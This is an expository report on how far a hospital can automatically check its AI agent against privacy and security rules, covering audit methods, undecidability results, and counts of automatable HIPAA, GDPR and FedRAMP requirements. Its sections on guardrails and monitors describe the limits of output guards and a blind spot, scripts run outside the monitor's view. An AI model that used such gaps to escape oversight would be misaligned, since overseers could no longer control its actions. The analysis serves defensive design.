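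Garg and colleagues proved that the original policy and the remaining one give the same result however the log grows. They also proved that the remainder contains only conditions the log left unknown, so the auditor never has to judge a condition that can already be decided from the log. Both proofs assume that new information only fills gaps. If a clerk later corrects a wrong date of death, the program has to check that patient's case again from the start.

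Each statement in the log also refers to a particular time. The question about Adams is whether the hospital suspected a crime when it sent the records, and a suspicion that arose a week later does not count. By the time of the audit, the doctor may no longer remember what she suspected then. The hospital could require her to record her suspicion before the agent sends anything, and a gate could then check for the record. But the record is a proxy, since a doctor can tick a box without suspecting anything.

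The paper's example is a stricter version of clause E that also requires an answer as soon as feasible, which leaves more for the auditor to decide. Alice asks for her medical record on day 3, and Bob in the records department sends her a message on day 11. The program can confirm the department and the deadline. The auditor still has to decide whether the message contained Alice's record, and whether it would have been feasible to answer on day 3 or day 7, the only earlier times in the log since her request. The researchers estimate that only 17 of HIPAA's 84 clauses on sending health information would leave no such questions, even if hospitals standardized their messages.

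### Inferring purpose from actions

Clause G also depends on the purpose of a disclosure, because the minimum necessary for billing differs from the minimum for medical research. In another example, Garg and colleagues assume each message has a label stating its purpose. A program can read the label, which may be false, but a person has to decide whether the stated purpose is a kind of treatment.

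Tschantz, Datta and Wing (2011), in *On the Semantics of Purpose Requirements in Privacy Policies*, propose a test that does not rely on labels. They say an action is for a purpose if the person chose it while planning to achieve that purpose. An auditor can therefore work out what someone pursuing only the permitted purpose would have done and compare this with the log.

In their example, a hospital doctor also owns a private practice that analyzes X-rays with a new technique. He takes an X-ray of a patient and sends her record to his practice. HIPAA allows this for treatment, but he may have done it for the fee. The auditor builds a model of the doctor's choices, known as a Markov decision process:

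- After taking the X-ray, the doctor has a 90% chance of being able to make a diagnosis at once.
- Otherwise he has to send the record to the practice, whose test has an 80% chance of producing a diagnosis.
- A diagnosis scores 12 points for treatment, and each step of delay multiplies its value by a fixed factor below 1.

An algorithm then finds the plans with the highest expected score. If the factor is 0.9 and the X-ray is clear, diagnosing immediately is worth 12 points, while sending the record first reduces this to 10.8. A doctor planning only for treatment would therefore never send the record of a patient whose X-ray is clear. If the log shows that he did, the auditor has found a violation.

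If the X-ray was unclear, sending the record is consistent with the best treatment plan. But a doctor who wanted only the fee would also have sent it, so the audit is inconclusive.

An action can pass this test without being necessary. If either of two specialists could make the diagnosis, sending the record to the first is not necessary, but its purpose is still treatment. Tschantz and colleagues require only that the action not be redundant. It is redundant if the doctor could leave it out, keep every other step the same and still reach the diagnosis.

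The wording of a policy determines what an auditor can prove. If a doctor may use a record *only for* treatment, actions that fit no treatment plan prove a violation, but actions that fit one don't prove compliance. If thelawful uses are instead limited by a *not for* profit rule, the auditor can prove compliance when the actions fit no profit plan, but can't prove a violation just because they fit one. Tschantz and colleagues consider it practically impossible to prove compliance with an "only for" rule, because some other purpose could nearly always explain the same actions. They think this matters little, since a person who passes the test is at least acting in a way that fits the permitted purpose. For "not for" rules, they advise auditors to concentrate on actions that fit the forbidden purpose and no permitted one.

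The test requires auditors to make much of the judgment when they build the model. Suppose the auditor believed that the private practice could improve even a clear diagnosis, raising its value from 12 points to 14. After the delay it would be worth 12.6, more than an immediate diagnosis, and the log that had proved a violation would be consistent with a treatment plan. The test also assumes that people plan rationally, so an honest mistake can look like a hidden motive. People often have several purposes at once, which the researchers could handle only in some cases. The method is therefore better for choosing which disclosures a person should examine than for deciding whether they were lawful.

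### Approval before a disclosure or audit afterwards

For clause G, the hospital can have a reviewer approve each disclosure before the agent sends it, or have an auditor examine disclosures later. The auditor often has better evidence, which is why Tschantz and colleagues focus on audits, but only the reviewer can prevent the disclosure.

Approval takes staff time and delays every disclosure, including the great majority that comply. An audit can cover a sample without delaying anyone. Suppose one disclosure in 100 contains too much, and a reviewer would catch 80% of these. Each review costs $10, before or after the disclosure, and waiting for approval costs another $5. Requiring approval for every disclosure then costs $15 per disclosure, while auditing a tenth of them costs an average of $1.

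If the harm is irreversible, the audit prevents none of it. Approval stops an excessive disclosure in 0.8% of cases, so the extra $14 is worth paying if such a disclosure does more than $1,750 of harm on average. Sending an insurer an unneeded billing code probably does less harm than that, while revealing a psychiatric diagnosis to a patient's employer could do far more. If a later correction could fully undo the harm, the hospital would do better to audit every disclosure, which costs $5 less than approval and avoids the delay.

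This calculation leaves out some effects. Reviewers who see hundreds of similar requests a day may stop reading them carefully, so approval may prevent less harm than the hospital expects. Audits can improve later disclosures if the hospital corrects its list whenever an auditor finds a mistake. The hospital could therefore let the agent send the listed fields for routine requests from insurers and have auditors check a sample. It could require approval only for sensitive records and unfamiliar recipients.

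Delay can also do irreversible harm. Under clause F, evidence of a crime may disappear while the police wait for the hospital to decide. The hospital would need a doctor on call with the authority to decide, since neither an automatic refusal nor an audit the following month would help.

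## Which checks an algorithm can decide at all

Some of the disagreement about where to check rules has a mathematical answer. Suppose the hospital's agent can write and run its own scripts, for example to sort a thousand records by date. The hospital wants a program that reads each script before it runs and reports whether the script will ever email a patient's record to an outsider. No program can do this correctly for every possible script, however much computing power the hospital buys.

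### Why no program can predict all others

In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no algorithm solves the halting problem, the problem of determining whether a given program will eventually stop or run forever. Suppose a program H always gave the right answer. A programmer could then write a program D that reads the text of any program and uses H to find out whether that program stops when given its own text as input. D then runs forever if H's answer is "stops", and stops if H's answer is "runs forever". If someone runs D on its own text, H's answer about D is wrong either way, so H cannot exist.

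The hospital's question is at least as hard as the halting problem. For any program P, we can write a script that runs P in isolation and then, if P finishes, emails record 4417 to a stranger. The script sends the record if and only if P finishes, so a checker that was right about every script would solve the halting problem.

Rice's theorem, from 1953, generalizes this argument. If a property depends only on what a program does, and some programs have it while others don't, no algorithm can decide for every program whether it has the property. Rice considered the results that programs return. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (Amer, Kinczel and Long, 2026) restates the theorem for the actions that programs perform, because a program can do harm without ever returning a result.

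If a script takes a forbidden action, such as sending the record, someone who runs it in a test environment will eventually see this happen, but if it never does, the tester may wait forever without finding out whether the script is safe. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (2026) studies this asymmetry in programs' observable behavior, using a relative of Rice's theorem.

A time limit makes the question decidable. For example, a checker can determine whether a script sends a record within its first million steps on a given input by simulating those steps.

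### What static checks, monitors and rewriting can enforce

Hamlen, Morrisett and Schneider (2006), in *Computability Classes for Enforcement Mechanisms*, compared static checks and monitors with program rewriting, which alters a program before it runs so that it cannot break the policy. Four of their examples show how the methods differ:

| Policy for an arbitrary program | Static check | Monitor | Rewriting |
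|---|---|---|---|
| It stops within 100 steps | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| It never writes to the disk's boot sector | No | Yes | Yes |
| It behaves as if a secret file did not exist | No | No | Yes |
| It stops on at least one input | No | No | No |

A static check can exactly enforce a policy if and only if the policy is decidable. A policy that limits a program to 100 steps is decidable because the program can read at most 100 symbols of input in that time, so a checker can try every input of that length.

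A monitor can enforce the boot-sector policy by stopping the program when it is about to write to the forbidden part of the disk, so it doesn't have to predict what the program will do. In principle a monitor can also enforce every policy that a static check can, by running the same check as soon as the program loads, provided both have the same information. If the static check can read the source code and the monitor has only the compiled program, each may be able to enforce policies that the other cannot.

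For every policy that a monitor can enforce, some algorithm eventually detects any program that violates the policy but may run forever on one that complies. Hamlen and colleagues showed that a monitor can't enforce every policy that has such an algorithm, although earlier researchers had assumed it could. Their example is a service that lends a resource to one program at a time and cannot take it back. When a program signals that it has finished, the service lends the resource to another. If the first program then uses the resource again, a monitor can detect the violation, but by then two programs have access. To prevent this, the monitor would have to determine whether the first program will ever use the resource again as soon as it signals that it has finished, which is as hard as the halting problem.

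Rewriting can enforce the secret-file policy without working out which programs would break it. The rewriter changes every request for the folder's contents so that the reply omits the file. Programs that would have reacted to the file no longer can, and the rest behave as before. The hospital could use the same idea to stop its agent from revealing to strangers whether somebody is a patient, a rule that no monitor can check from a single trace. It would give the software that answers strangers no access to patient data, so the answers could not depend on that data.

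A static check may be the better choice even when a monitor can enforce more, because it doesn't slow the program down and it finds a violation before there is any half-finished work to undo.

### Whether a right can ever leak

Clause A forbids the agent from ever holding permission to open psychotherapy notes. This is easy to check for a fixed table of permissions, but in many systems users can create files and pass rights to each other. Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman (1976), in *Protection in Operating Systems*, modeled such a system as a table with a row for each user or program and a column for each object. Each cell lists the rights that user or program has to the object. Commands change the table. Each command tests whether certain rights are present and, if they are, carries out a fixed list of steps, such as adding a right or creating a file. For example, one command might let a file's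 owner give anyone the right to read it. A right leaks if some sequence of commands adds it to a cell that did not contain it before.

Harrison and colleagues proved that no algorithm can decide for every such system whether a given right can leak. Their proof builds a computer out of permissions. It imitates a Turing machine, a simple mathematical model of a computer that reads and writes symbols on a long tape:

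- Each cell of the tape becomes a user, who owns the user representing the next cell.
- The symbol in a cell becomes a right that the user holds over itself.
- Another right shows where the machine is on the tape and what state it is in.
- Each move of the machine becomes a command that deletes some of these rights and adds others. When the machine needs more tape, the command creates a new user.

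The right that represents the machine's final state leaks if and only if the machine reaches that state. No algorithm can decide for every machine whether it reaches its final state, so none can decide for every permission system whether a right leaks.

The proof uses only ordinary operations, so no algorithm can work for every combination of them, although no hospital would arrange its permissions like this. There is even a single fixed set of commands for which no algorithm gives the right answer for every starting table.

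The 1976 definition concerns whether a right can leak to anybody, while clause A concerns one agent. Tripunitara and Li showed in *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited* that it is also undecidable whether a particular user can obtain a particular right to a particular object.

In some restricted systems, such as those where every command performs only one step, an algorithm can always determine whether a right can leak. Tripunitara and Li found and corrected a mistake in the original proof, and the result still holds. The proof had ignored commands that delete rights, which matter because the 1976 definition counts deleting a right and entering it again as a leak. However, Harrison and colleagues themselves considered systems with one-step commands unrealistic, since a user could not create a file and become its owner in one command.

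If commands can perform several steps but cannot create users or objects, the problem is decidable but PSPACE-complete, so no known algorithm is fast in every case. According to O'Reilly's *Chapter 3. Foundational Results*, Jones, Lipton and Snyder presented a more specialized system in the same year that can be checked in time proportional to its size. But Sandhu (1992) observed in *The Typed Access Matrix Model* that most security policies of practical interest fall into the undecidable cases of the 1976 model.

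The hospital can avoid the general problem by requiring all permission changes to go through one program, which checks clause A against the proposed new table before accepting it. The hospital then doesn't need to predict every future change. Each check is decidable, and together they keep the agent from ever obtaining the right.

### Guards on text and monitors of named actions

Amer and colleagues asked when a guardrail on a language model's output can be perfect. In their model, a policy is a set of forbidden texts. A guard is a program that reads the prompt and the output, always finishes, and either blocks the output or passes it. The guard is exact if it blocks every forbidden output and passes all others.

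Their Theorem 1 assumes that the model could produce any finite text, given the right prompt and the right random choices. An exact guard then exists if and only if the policy is decidable. One direction is easy: if an algorithm can decide whether a text is forbidden, the guard can run it on every output. For the other direction, suppose somebody has an exact guard. They could use it to decide whether any text w is forbidden:

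1. They need a prompt on which the model can actually produce w, because the guard only has to be right about outputs that can occur. To find one, they list all combinations of prompt and random choices in a fixed order.
2. They run the model on each combination until it produces w. This search always ends, because the model can produce every text.
3. They give the guard that prompt together with w. Since the guard is exact, it blocks w if and only if w is forbidden.

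This procedure would decide the policy, so an undecidable policy cannot have an exact guard.

Every guard for an undecidable policy is wrong about infinitely many texts, so fixing mistakes one at a time can't remove them all. If a guard made only finitely many mistakes, a programmer could add a list of corrections, and the corrected guard would decide the policy, which is impossible. A guard with no errors of one kind, misses or false blocks, has infinitely many of the other. The same limit applies to a guard that is a language model.

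The assumption that the model can produce every text is stronger than necessary. For the hospital's policy on scripts, it is enough to assume that the agent can write every script of the form "run P, then email the record". But anyone applying the theorem to a real model must justify even this weaker assumption, because real models have length limits.

Unlike the guard, a monitor can let the script run and stop it just before it emails a record to an outsider. The monitor is exact if the hospital can specify the forbidden actions and the monitor can observe and stop every one of them. Amer and colleagues conclude that controlling an agent's actions at the boundary of the system is better than judging in advance the text that requests them.

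This works only if the harmful action happens where the monitor can observe it. Suppose the agent writes a script that a supplier will run on its own computers. The hospital's monitor can observe the delivery but not what the script does afterwards. To prevent harm, the monitor would have to decide before delivery whether the script is harmful, which is the same undecidable question the guard has to answer.

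### Checking whether a rule can ever apply

Even if a gate can enforce a rule, the person who wrote the rule may not be able to analyze it in advance. A useful basic test is whether a policy ever forbids anything, since one that never does probably contains a mistake. Ray shows in Theorem 6 that this test is undecidable if the policy language has two counters that can go up, go down and be tested for zero.

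Two such counters, with a finite list of instructions, can imitate any computer program. Ray turns each such program into a policy. Every action of a certain kind advances the program by one instruction, and the policy forbids the action that would make the program halt, so it forbids something if and only if the program halts. A gate can still enforce the policy easily by updating the counters after each action and refusing any action that would make the program halt. But no algorithm can determine beforehand, for every such policy, whether the gate will ever refuse anything.

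Theorem 7 gives a more limited language in which the test is decidable. Counters can only go up, and rules can compare them only with fixed numbers. A rule about recipients must treat each recipient separately. Clause C, the daily cap on payments to one recipient, fits these limits, and two simplifications make it possible to analyze:

- With a cap of $1,000 and payments in whole dollars, the checker can treat all totals above $1,000 as the same, because a total never comes down again. It has to consider only 1,002 values: 0 to 1,000, and "over the cap".
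- If a series of payments to many recipients breaks the cap for one of them, the payments to that recipient alone would also break it. The checker can therefore examine a single imaginary recipient instead of every possible combination.

Each new day gets a new counter, so no counter has to go back to zero. Clause D, which stops all sending after a patient withdraws consent, fits too, as do quotas and rate limits. The test is in PSPACE, so it can be slow for a complicated policy, but it always finishes with the right answer.

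A small addition to the language, such as letting rules compare two counters, can make analysis undecidable again. For example, total refunds and total payments received each only go up, but the difference between them can go up and down, so the two together can act as one of the counters in Theorem 6. No algorithm can analyze every policy in a language that allows such comparisons freely, although a single rule that refunds may never exceed payments is easy to enforce and may be easy to analyze by itself.

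### Bounds, restricted languages and conservative checks

Real computers have finite memory and real models have a maximum output length, so in principle every one of these questions is decidable. For any given length limit there are only finitely many forbidden outputs, so an exact guard exists, even if it is just an enormous list of those outputs. But Amer and colleagues point out that for an undecidable policy, no algorithm can produce the correct guard for every length limit.

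A check can also take impossibly long. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) considers a verifier that observes what a finite agent does without examining how it works. To be right about every agent, the verifier must observe each one for at least (B + 1)^L + L − 1 rounds, where L and B are the limits on the agent's size. With L = 100 and B = 1, this is more than 10^30 rounds. A verifier that stops earlier will give the same answer for some safe agent and some unsafe one. A bound helps in practice only if it is small, such as a limit of a million steps for a script.

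Restricting the language is often more useful. A policy that bans a list of phrases is decidable, and a simple program can check a text against it in time proportional to the text's length. Adding a single feature to a language can make it undecidable. An algorithm can decide every statement about whole numbers that uses only addition, but no algorithm can decide all statements that may also use multiplication. AWS left general loops out of Cedar, its access-control language, to keep the analysis of Cedar's rules decidable. The hospital could likewise restrict its agent's scripts to a small language without unlimited loops, in which every script stops within a number of steps that a checker can calculate from the script's text.

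If the agent needs a general programming language, the hospital can still use a conservative check, which accepts a script only if it can establish that the script complies. Hamlen and colleagues give the example of a policy that programs must eventually stop. A checker could accept only programs that stop within 100 steps. Every program it accepts would comply, but it would also reject a program that stops after 101. Similarly, the hospital could reject any script that contains a command for sending data, even if the command would never run. This check would also miss violations if the script language offered a hidden way to send data.

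Another option is to ask whoever wrote the script for a proof that it complies. Finding a proof may be very hard, but a fairly simple program can check one in finite time. The hospital could then run any script that comes with a valid proof and reject the others, including some that comply but whose authors found no proof.

A conservative check can cause harm. Amer and colleagues warn against assuming that false blocks are only inconvenient, since a guard might block a warning or a remedy. If the hospital's checker rejects a script that alerts doctors to dangerous drug combinations, patients could be harmed even though no forbidden data has left the hospital.

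### Error rates, attackers and vague rules

A guard can be wrong about infinitely many texts and still rarely make a mistake in use, because most of those texts may never occur. Amer and colleagues show that the average error can be made arbitrarily close to zero. Suppose the hospital wants a guard that never passes a forbidden text and wrongly blocks fewer than one output in 1,000. However the model's outputs are distributed, some finite collection of texts accounts for more than 99.9% of them. A guard that passes the permitted texts in this collection and blocks everything else meets both requirements.

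This proves that such a guard exists, but not that anyone can build it. To build it, somebody would first have to sort the collection correctly, and for an undecidable policy, no single algorithm can do this for every finite collection. The hospital therefore can't use the theorems to predict how often a real guard will make mistakes, and has to measure the error rate instead.

Measurements on ordinary use can be misleading if someone is trying to get past the guard. Suppose one use in 1,000 comes from an attacker, half of the attackers get a forbidden output through, and each success costs at least $10,000. The expected loss is then at least $5 per use, even if the guard is almost perfect on other requests. This calculation also applies to decidable policies, because the hospital may not have installed an exact guard even if one exists.

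The theorems also assume that the policy specifies exactly which texts or actions it forbids. Clause G, which allows the agent to disclose only the minimum necessary, does not. A machine that could solve the halting problem could predict whether any script will send a patient's date of admission to an insurer, but someone would still have to tell it whether the insurer needs that date.

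## How much of real law and organizational policy falls into each class

Someone has to read the hospital's policies and count how many clauses a program can check, because no theorem gives the number. The answer depends heavily on what they count. For example, a single table of HIPAA clauses supports figures of 1%, 20% and 80%.

### HIPAA's disclosure clauses

That table comes from Garg and colleagues, who used an earlier translation into logic of all 84 HIPAA clauses on sending health information. Each translated clause combines elementary conditions, such as "the recipient is the patient's doctor". Of 881 conditions, 303 (about a third) were objective. The rest were subjective, meaning they needed human input.

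The researchers then estimated that a hospital could make 402 of the other 578 objective with modest design effort, such as standardizing the format of its messages. A program could then settle 705 of the 881 conditions, or 80%. The clauses would then divide as follows:

| Conditions a program could settle after the redesign | Clauses |
|---|---|
| All | 17 |
| At least 80%, but not all | 24 |
| 50% to 79% | 29 |
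| 25% to 49% | 8 |
| None | 6 |

The 17 clauses in the first row are 20% of the total. Without the redesign, only one of the 84 clauses has no subjective conditions, which gives the 1% figure.

Four of the hospital's seven clauses have close relatives in the table:

| HIPAA rule behind | Conditions | Objective as written | Objective after redesign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clause A (psychotherapy notes) | 41 | 4 | 41 |
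| Clause E (answer within 30 days) | 95 | 41 | 84 |
| Clause F (suspicious death) | 6 | 3 | 4 |
| Clause G (minimum necessary) | 3 | 1 | 2 |

Clause G scores 67%, but the remaining condition is presumably whether the disclosure was the minimum necessary, which is the point of the clause. The percentage also ignores how the conditions are combined. Suppose four of a clause's five conditions are objective and true, and the fifth is subjective. The clause scores 80% whether "and" or "or" joins them, but a person has to decide the case only if it is "and".

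Five long clauses of the 84 also raise the overall share of conditions that a program could settle. They contain 314 of the 881 conditions, and without them the share falls from 80% to 73%. Three of the five require a valid authorization from the patient and have 41 or 42 conditions each, probably because each repeats the same requirements for the authorization form.

The hospital would care more about the share of disclosures that need human judgment, which the table doesn't show. Garg and colleagues point out that they would need real data on how often each clause applies. The clause that lets a hospital disclose records for its own treatment, payment and operations is probably one of the most heavily used. Two of its six conditions stay subjective even after the redesign. If most of the hospital's disclosures fall under this clause, most of them could still need human judgment.

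These figures are estimates because the researchers had not yet run their method on real records. The figures also cover what a program can determine from a log, and checking a log may come too late to prevent a violation. Chowdhury and colleagues found that the running summaries that make monitoring fast don't suit several HIPAA requirements. Checking those requirements means searching the stored log.

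### Which GDPR articles a monitor can check

Arfelt and colleagues sorted the GDPR's 99 articles by whether a program could check them from a log of events. Counting the articles in their lists gives four groups:

- 47 articles don't bear on whether a particular organization complies. They cover matters such as the law's scope, the regulators and the penalties.
- 33 concern how an organization is set up and run, such as the duty to appoint a data protection officer.
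- 10 articles, and parts of three others, mostly regulate content or need interpretation. One example is the rule that personal data must be accurate.
- 8 articles contain parts that the researchers translated into temporal logic, including the rules on consent, access and erasure.

These add up to 98. The missing one is Article 9, on health data and other sensitive information, which a hospital would almost certainly need to include.

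The researchers wrote 11 formulas for the last group, two of which no monitor can check. One represents the rule against keeping data longer than necessary as "whatever the organization collects, it eventually deletes". This is a liveness property, so no finite log can violate it. A hospital could make it checkable by setting a deletion date for each kind of record, but somebody would have to decide how long is necessary.

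The other formula represents data minimization, the GDPR's counterpart to clause G, as "whatever the organization collects, it eventually uses". It has the same problem and is also too strict, because an airline may properly ask for an emergency contact and delete it unused after a safe flight.

Both formulas come from Article 5, so seven articles have at least one part that a monitor can check. That is 7% of all 99 articles, 13% of the 52 that are relevant to an organization's compliance, and 37% of the 19 that remain after removing those on how the organization is run.

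The last step removes some rules that a program could check. Article 33 requires an organization to report a data breach to the regulator within 72 hours where feasible, a deadline much like the one in clause E. Arfelt and colleagues set such duties aside partly because they don't arise at scale. Automating them may not be worth the trouble, even though it is possible.

Even for the seven articles, the monitor checks only part of what the law requires. It can confirm that an organization claimed a legal basis before using somebody's data, but not that the claim would hold up in court. It can confirm that a notice went out, but not that the notice contained the right information. The researchers leave those questions to human auditors, who would inspect samples.

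Gaps in the available records further limit what can be checked. Arfelt and colleagues tested their formulas on the log of a Danish foundation that gives grants to lawyers and architects, with 12,151 events from 587 applications. The log had no entries for "consent" or "legal basis", so they used their knowledge of the process to translate its events into these terms. For example, they counted submitting an application as consent, because applicants had to tick a box. The log had no data for checking the right of access.

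The monitor found 17 violations. In seven cases, the system held an applicant's account number before the foundation had approved the grant and needed the number. In eight, the applicant withdrew the application but the foundation never deleted it. The other two were a payment with no recorded approval and a payment recorded after the file was closed. The log predates the GDPR, so the foundation had broken no law at the time. Still, the test shows that a few formulas can find real problems in ordinary business records.

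### Security settings and controls

Organizations' own policies often draw on published security standards. The Center for Internet Security (CIS), a US nonprofit, publishes Benchmarks of recommended settings for common software. It labels each recommendation "Automated" if a tool can fully determine whether a system passes, and "Manual" otherwise. In the Benchmark for AWS accounts, a tool can check that the root user, which has full access to the account, has no access key. Keeping contact details current is manual because a program can't determine whether a listed phone number still reaches the right person.

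These labels cover technical settings, which are among the easiest things to check. ISO 27001, an international standard for managing information security, also covers staff, suppliers and buildings. *Information Security Automation* (Montesino and Fenz, 2011) estimated that about 30% of the standard's controls could be automated. That figure is now largely out of date, since the standard had 133 controls then and has 93 in its 2022 edition.

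FedRAMP, the US program that certifies cloud services for federal agencies, has made automation part of certification. Its new path, called 20x, asks providers to demonstrate outcomes known as Key Security Indicators. A pilot that ran from November 2025 to March 2026 had 56 indicators for low-impact services and 61 for moderate-impact ones, according to FedRAMP's *20x Phase 2*. AWS describes a requirement that automated validation cover at least 70% of the indicators, which is 43 of the 61 for moderate-impact services. *FedRAMP 20x Decoded* (2026), by Schellman, a firm that assesses providers, says FedRAMP reportedly rejected packages below about that level.

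The rules FedRAMP launched in June 2026 set no such percentage. Under FedRAMP's *Security Decision Record* (2026), a provider must instead verify for each indicator that its automation is accurate and sufficient, or that a measure doesn't need automation. Schellman reports that most providers are "partially automated", so assessors have to explain in writing where the automation stops.

FedRAMP's *Key Security Indicators* (2026) now lists 46 indicators, only eight of which mention automation in their wording. One of the eight requires providers to generate inventories of their systems automatically. Seven other indicators call for reviews of how effective things like staff training or security spending are, and another calls for providers to review and demonstrate executive support.

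Shortening the list can change the percentage automated without any new automation. A provider that had automated 40 of the 61 pilot indicators (66%) would rise to 87% if all 40 stayed on the new list of 46.

### Why the percentages are not comparable

These counts use different units. A HIPAA clause can contain from one to 95 conditions, a GDPR article can contain a dozen duties, and a security control may be a single setting or a whole training program. Splitting a control into ten smaller ones, nine of them easy to check, would raise the automated share without changing the organization's duties.

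They also differ in what "automated" means. A program may check what people did, or only whether a document about it exists. An early version of FedRAMP's training indicator required all employees to receive security awareness training, which a program can check from attendance records. FedRAMP then added that employees must be familiar with all relevant policies, which attendance doesn't establish. The current version requires the provider to keep reviewing whether the training is effective. A program can confirm that a review took place last month, but not that it was done carefully.

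To keep providers from relying on paperwork, FedRAMP's *Independent Verification and Validation* (2026) requires evidence both that a measure is in place and that it works. For a firewall, the provider must show the rules that should block traffic and show that they do block it. Independent assessors must examine the measures themselves, including the code where appropriate, at least once a year.

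None of the counts separates static checks from runtime monitoring. Garg and colleagues distinguish what a program can decide from what needs a person, while Arfelt and colleagues consider only what can be seen in a log. The CIS labels come closest to static checks because they concern settings, but a tool usually reads those settings from a running system. The hospital therefore can't add these numbers to find what share of its policies it could verify in advance.

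Researchers also tend to choose texts that suit their tools. *GDPR Modelling for Log-Based Compliance Checking* models what it calls a "core subset" of the regulation. *Towards an Enforceable GDPR Specification* (2024) notes that earlier projects formalized smaller portions of privacy laws, often interpreting them for one application. This is a sensible way to develop a method, but success on the chosen portion is weak evidence about the rest of the law. The HIPAA count is less selective because it includes every clause on sending health information, though it leaves out HIPAA's other duties.

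Experts may classify the same rule differently. Arfelt and colleagues put the right to have data corrected among the articles that a monitor can't check. Four years later, Hublet and colleagues included it in their enforcement system, which can order an application to make the correction. Both may be right, because a program can make sure a requested correction happens, but a person may still have to decide whether the new data are accurate.

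### What a decisive study would need

A better study would start with a random sample of whole policies, including the parts that nobody expects to automate. At least two people, ideally a lawyer and an engineer, would independently divide each policy into conditions. For each condition, they would record whether a program could determine whether it is met before the system runs, before a particular action, only afterwards, or not at all. They would also record whether the program would check the conduct itself or only evidence of it.

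The study should report how often the raters agreed, with a correction for luck. Suppose two raters sort 100 clauses into "program" and "person", and each assigns 70 to "program". If they agree on 80 clauses, that sounds high, but raters who assigned the labels at random in the same proportions would agree on about 58, since 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58. A common measure, Cohen's kappa, compares the improvement over chance with the largest possible improvement:

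κ = (0.80 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58) ≈ 0.52

The raters' agreement is therefore only about halfway between chance and perfect. Each would report that a program can check 70 of the 100 clauses, but both would put only 60 of the same clauses in that group, and they would disagree about 20 others. A study with only one rater could not detect this disagreement.

Raters can agree and still be wrong, since both may overestimate what a program can check. The researchers should therefore build checks for a sample of the clauses marked "program", run them on real cases and compare the results with expert decisions. They could then use records of how often each clause applies to estimate the share of actions, as well as clauses, that need a person.

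FedRAMP's assessors may already have some of the necessary data. The pilot rules in FedRAMP's *Persistent Validation and Assessment* required them to combine quantitative assessment with expert judgment and to document which they applied to each aspect. The pilot received 14 qualifying submissions (FedRAMP, 2026). If several assessors independently classified the same submissions, their records would show how far professionals agree on what can be automated.

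## Whether a rule keeps its meaning when it is turned into code

A program checks the encoded version of a rule, so a proof about that version applies to the original rule only if the encoding preserves its meaning. Clause D forbids the hospital's agent from sending anything after a patient withdraws consent. Suppose a programmer encodes this as "the patient has signed a consent form". A solver could correctly prove that the gate never lets a document out without a signed form, but the agent could still write to a patient who signed in March and withdrew consent in May.

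### Three coders and one copyright statute

In late 2020, Witt and colleagues tested how far people agree when they encode the same law. Three legally trained research assistants, who already worked together on a larger encoding project, translated parts of the Australian Copyright Act into a language that implements defeasible deontic logic. They had up to 7.5 hours a week for two weeks.

Each coder had to define basic terms, such as "the purpose is research or study", and then combine them into if-then rules. In the first week, the coders worked alone on four exceptions to copyright, including those for research and news reporting. They began the second week with a two-hour meeting to agree on key terms, then separately encoded three other sections, on what copyright covers and how people infringe it.

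The researchers compared the coders in pairs. They divided the number of terms that two coders shared by the average number each had written, and did the same for rules. For example, if one coder wrote 60 terms, the other wrote 40 and they shared 25, the similarity would be 25/50, or 50%. The averages over the three pairs were:

| | Week 1 | Week 2, after agreeing key terms |
|---|---|---|
| Terms as submitted | 4.27% | 57.64% |
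| Terms after cleaning | 39.62% | 84.86% |
| Rules as submitted | 0% | 1.01% |
| Rules after cleaning | 16.85% | 38.72% |

Cleaning removed differences in form, such as capitalization, verb tense and the use of words like "the". The researchers also repaired rules that the software could not run.

The coders shared more terms partly because the experiment had them write a common list first. The low figures for rules may partly reflect the measure, because a single different term can make two rules count as different. If a rule uses five terms and each has an 85% chance of matching, all five match only about 44% of the time. *Converting copyright legislation into machine-executable code* (Witt, Huggins and colleagues, 2021), a preliminary paper on the experiment, gives three likely reasons for the remaining differences: statutes are hard to interpret, coders split them into larger or smaller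 pieces, and the coding language offers several ways to write the same thing.

### When different code means different law

The last of these reasons is harmless. A coder can write "if A or B, then C" as one rule or as two. One section of the Act gives copyright owners a rental right that does not apply to computer programs. One coder added "not a computer program" to the rule's conditions, while another wrote a general rule, an exception for computer programs, and a statement that the exception prevails. Both versions give the same result for every work.

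Other differences could change the result. One coder treated "research or study" as a single term, while another separated the two. The single term might lose an important distinction, because an Australian court had considered research and study separately. The Act also lists five matters that must be weighed in deciding whether a use of a work is fair. Two coders encoded these as obligations, but the third encoded them as facts, which leaves a program with no duty to enforce. In the printed rules, only one coder included how much of the work someone copied, though the others may have put this in a separate rule.

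The hospital needs to know whether two encodings give the same answer in every case, which the similarity of their text does not measure. If both encodings use the same terms, a program can run them on every combination of values and list the disagreements. Ten yes-or-no terms have 1,024 combinations. The program cannot make this comparison if the coders named and divided the terms differently. This may be a better reason to agree on terms first than the rise in similarity.

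Two encodings can also agree and both be wrong. As with the GDPR, only a court can settle what the text means, so Witt and colleagues had no authoritative answer to score the three coders against. They recommend a process called legal alignment, in which coders read each provision in its context, consider its purpose, and then test the code against decided cases. They had time for only a few such tests. They acknowledge that three people are too few to generalize from, and that the two weeks are not directly comparable because the coders worked on different sections.

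Some earlier projects paid little attention to interpretation. *From Rules as Code to Mindset Strategies and Aligned Interpretive Approaches* (Burdon, Huggins and colleagues, 2024) quotes a 1987 paper on encoding British welfare law, which described accuracy as "not a critical consideration" in its experiment. That may be acceptable in a demonstration, but not in software that decides claims. Burdon and colleagues also cite a count of 48 possible readings of a two-sentence provision, all due to ambiguous syntax. They encoded an Australian law on the sale of financial products, together with the regulator's guidance on it, and concluded that different coding tasks need different ways of reading the law and that complex legislation needs a combination of them.

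### Errors that the builders did not notice

People who build legal software may be poorly placed to find its mistakes. In *Code-ifying the Law*, Escher, Bilik and colleagues (2024) had law and computer-science students create legal software, and the students did not recognize the errors in their own tools. The researchers blame the divide between the two disciplines and advise policymakers to be more skeptical of such software.

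The way agencies organize the work can make a rule more likely to change meaning when it is turned into code. Merigoux and colleagues found that programmers in French agencies write code from a specification in ordinary language, often without consulting the statute. If the specification misstates the law, comparing the code with the specification won't reveal the error.

Australia's Robodebt scheme shows how much harm such an error can do. The government's welfare agency used automated data matching to identify people it had supposedly overpaid, and raised debts against them. The law based benefits on a person's income in each fortnight, but the software often took annual income from tax records and spread it evenly over the year.

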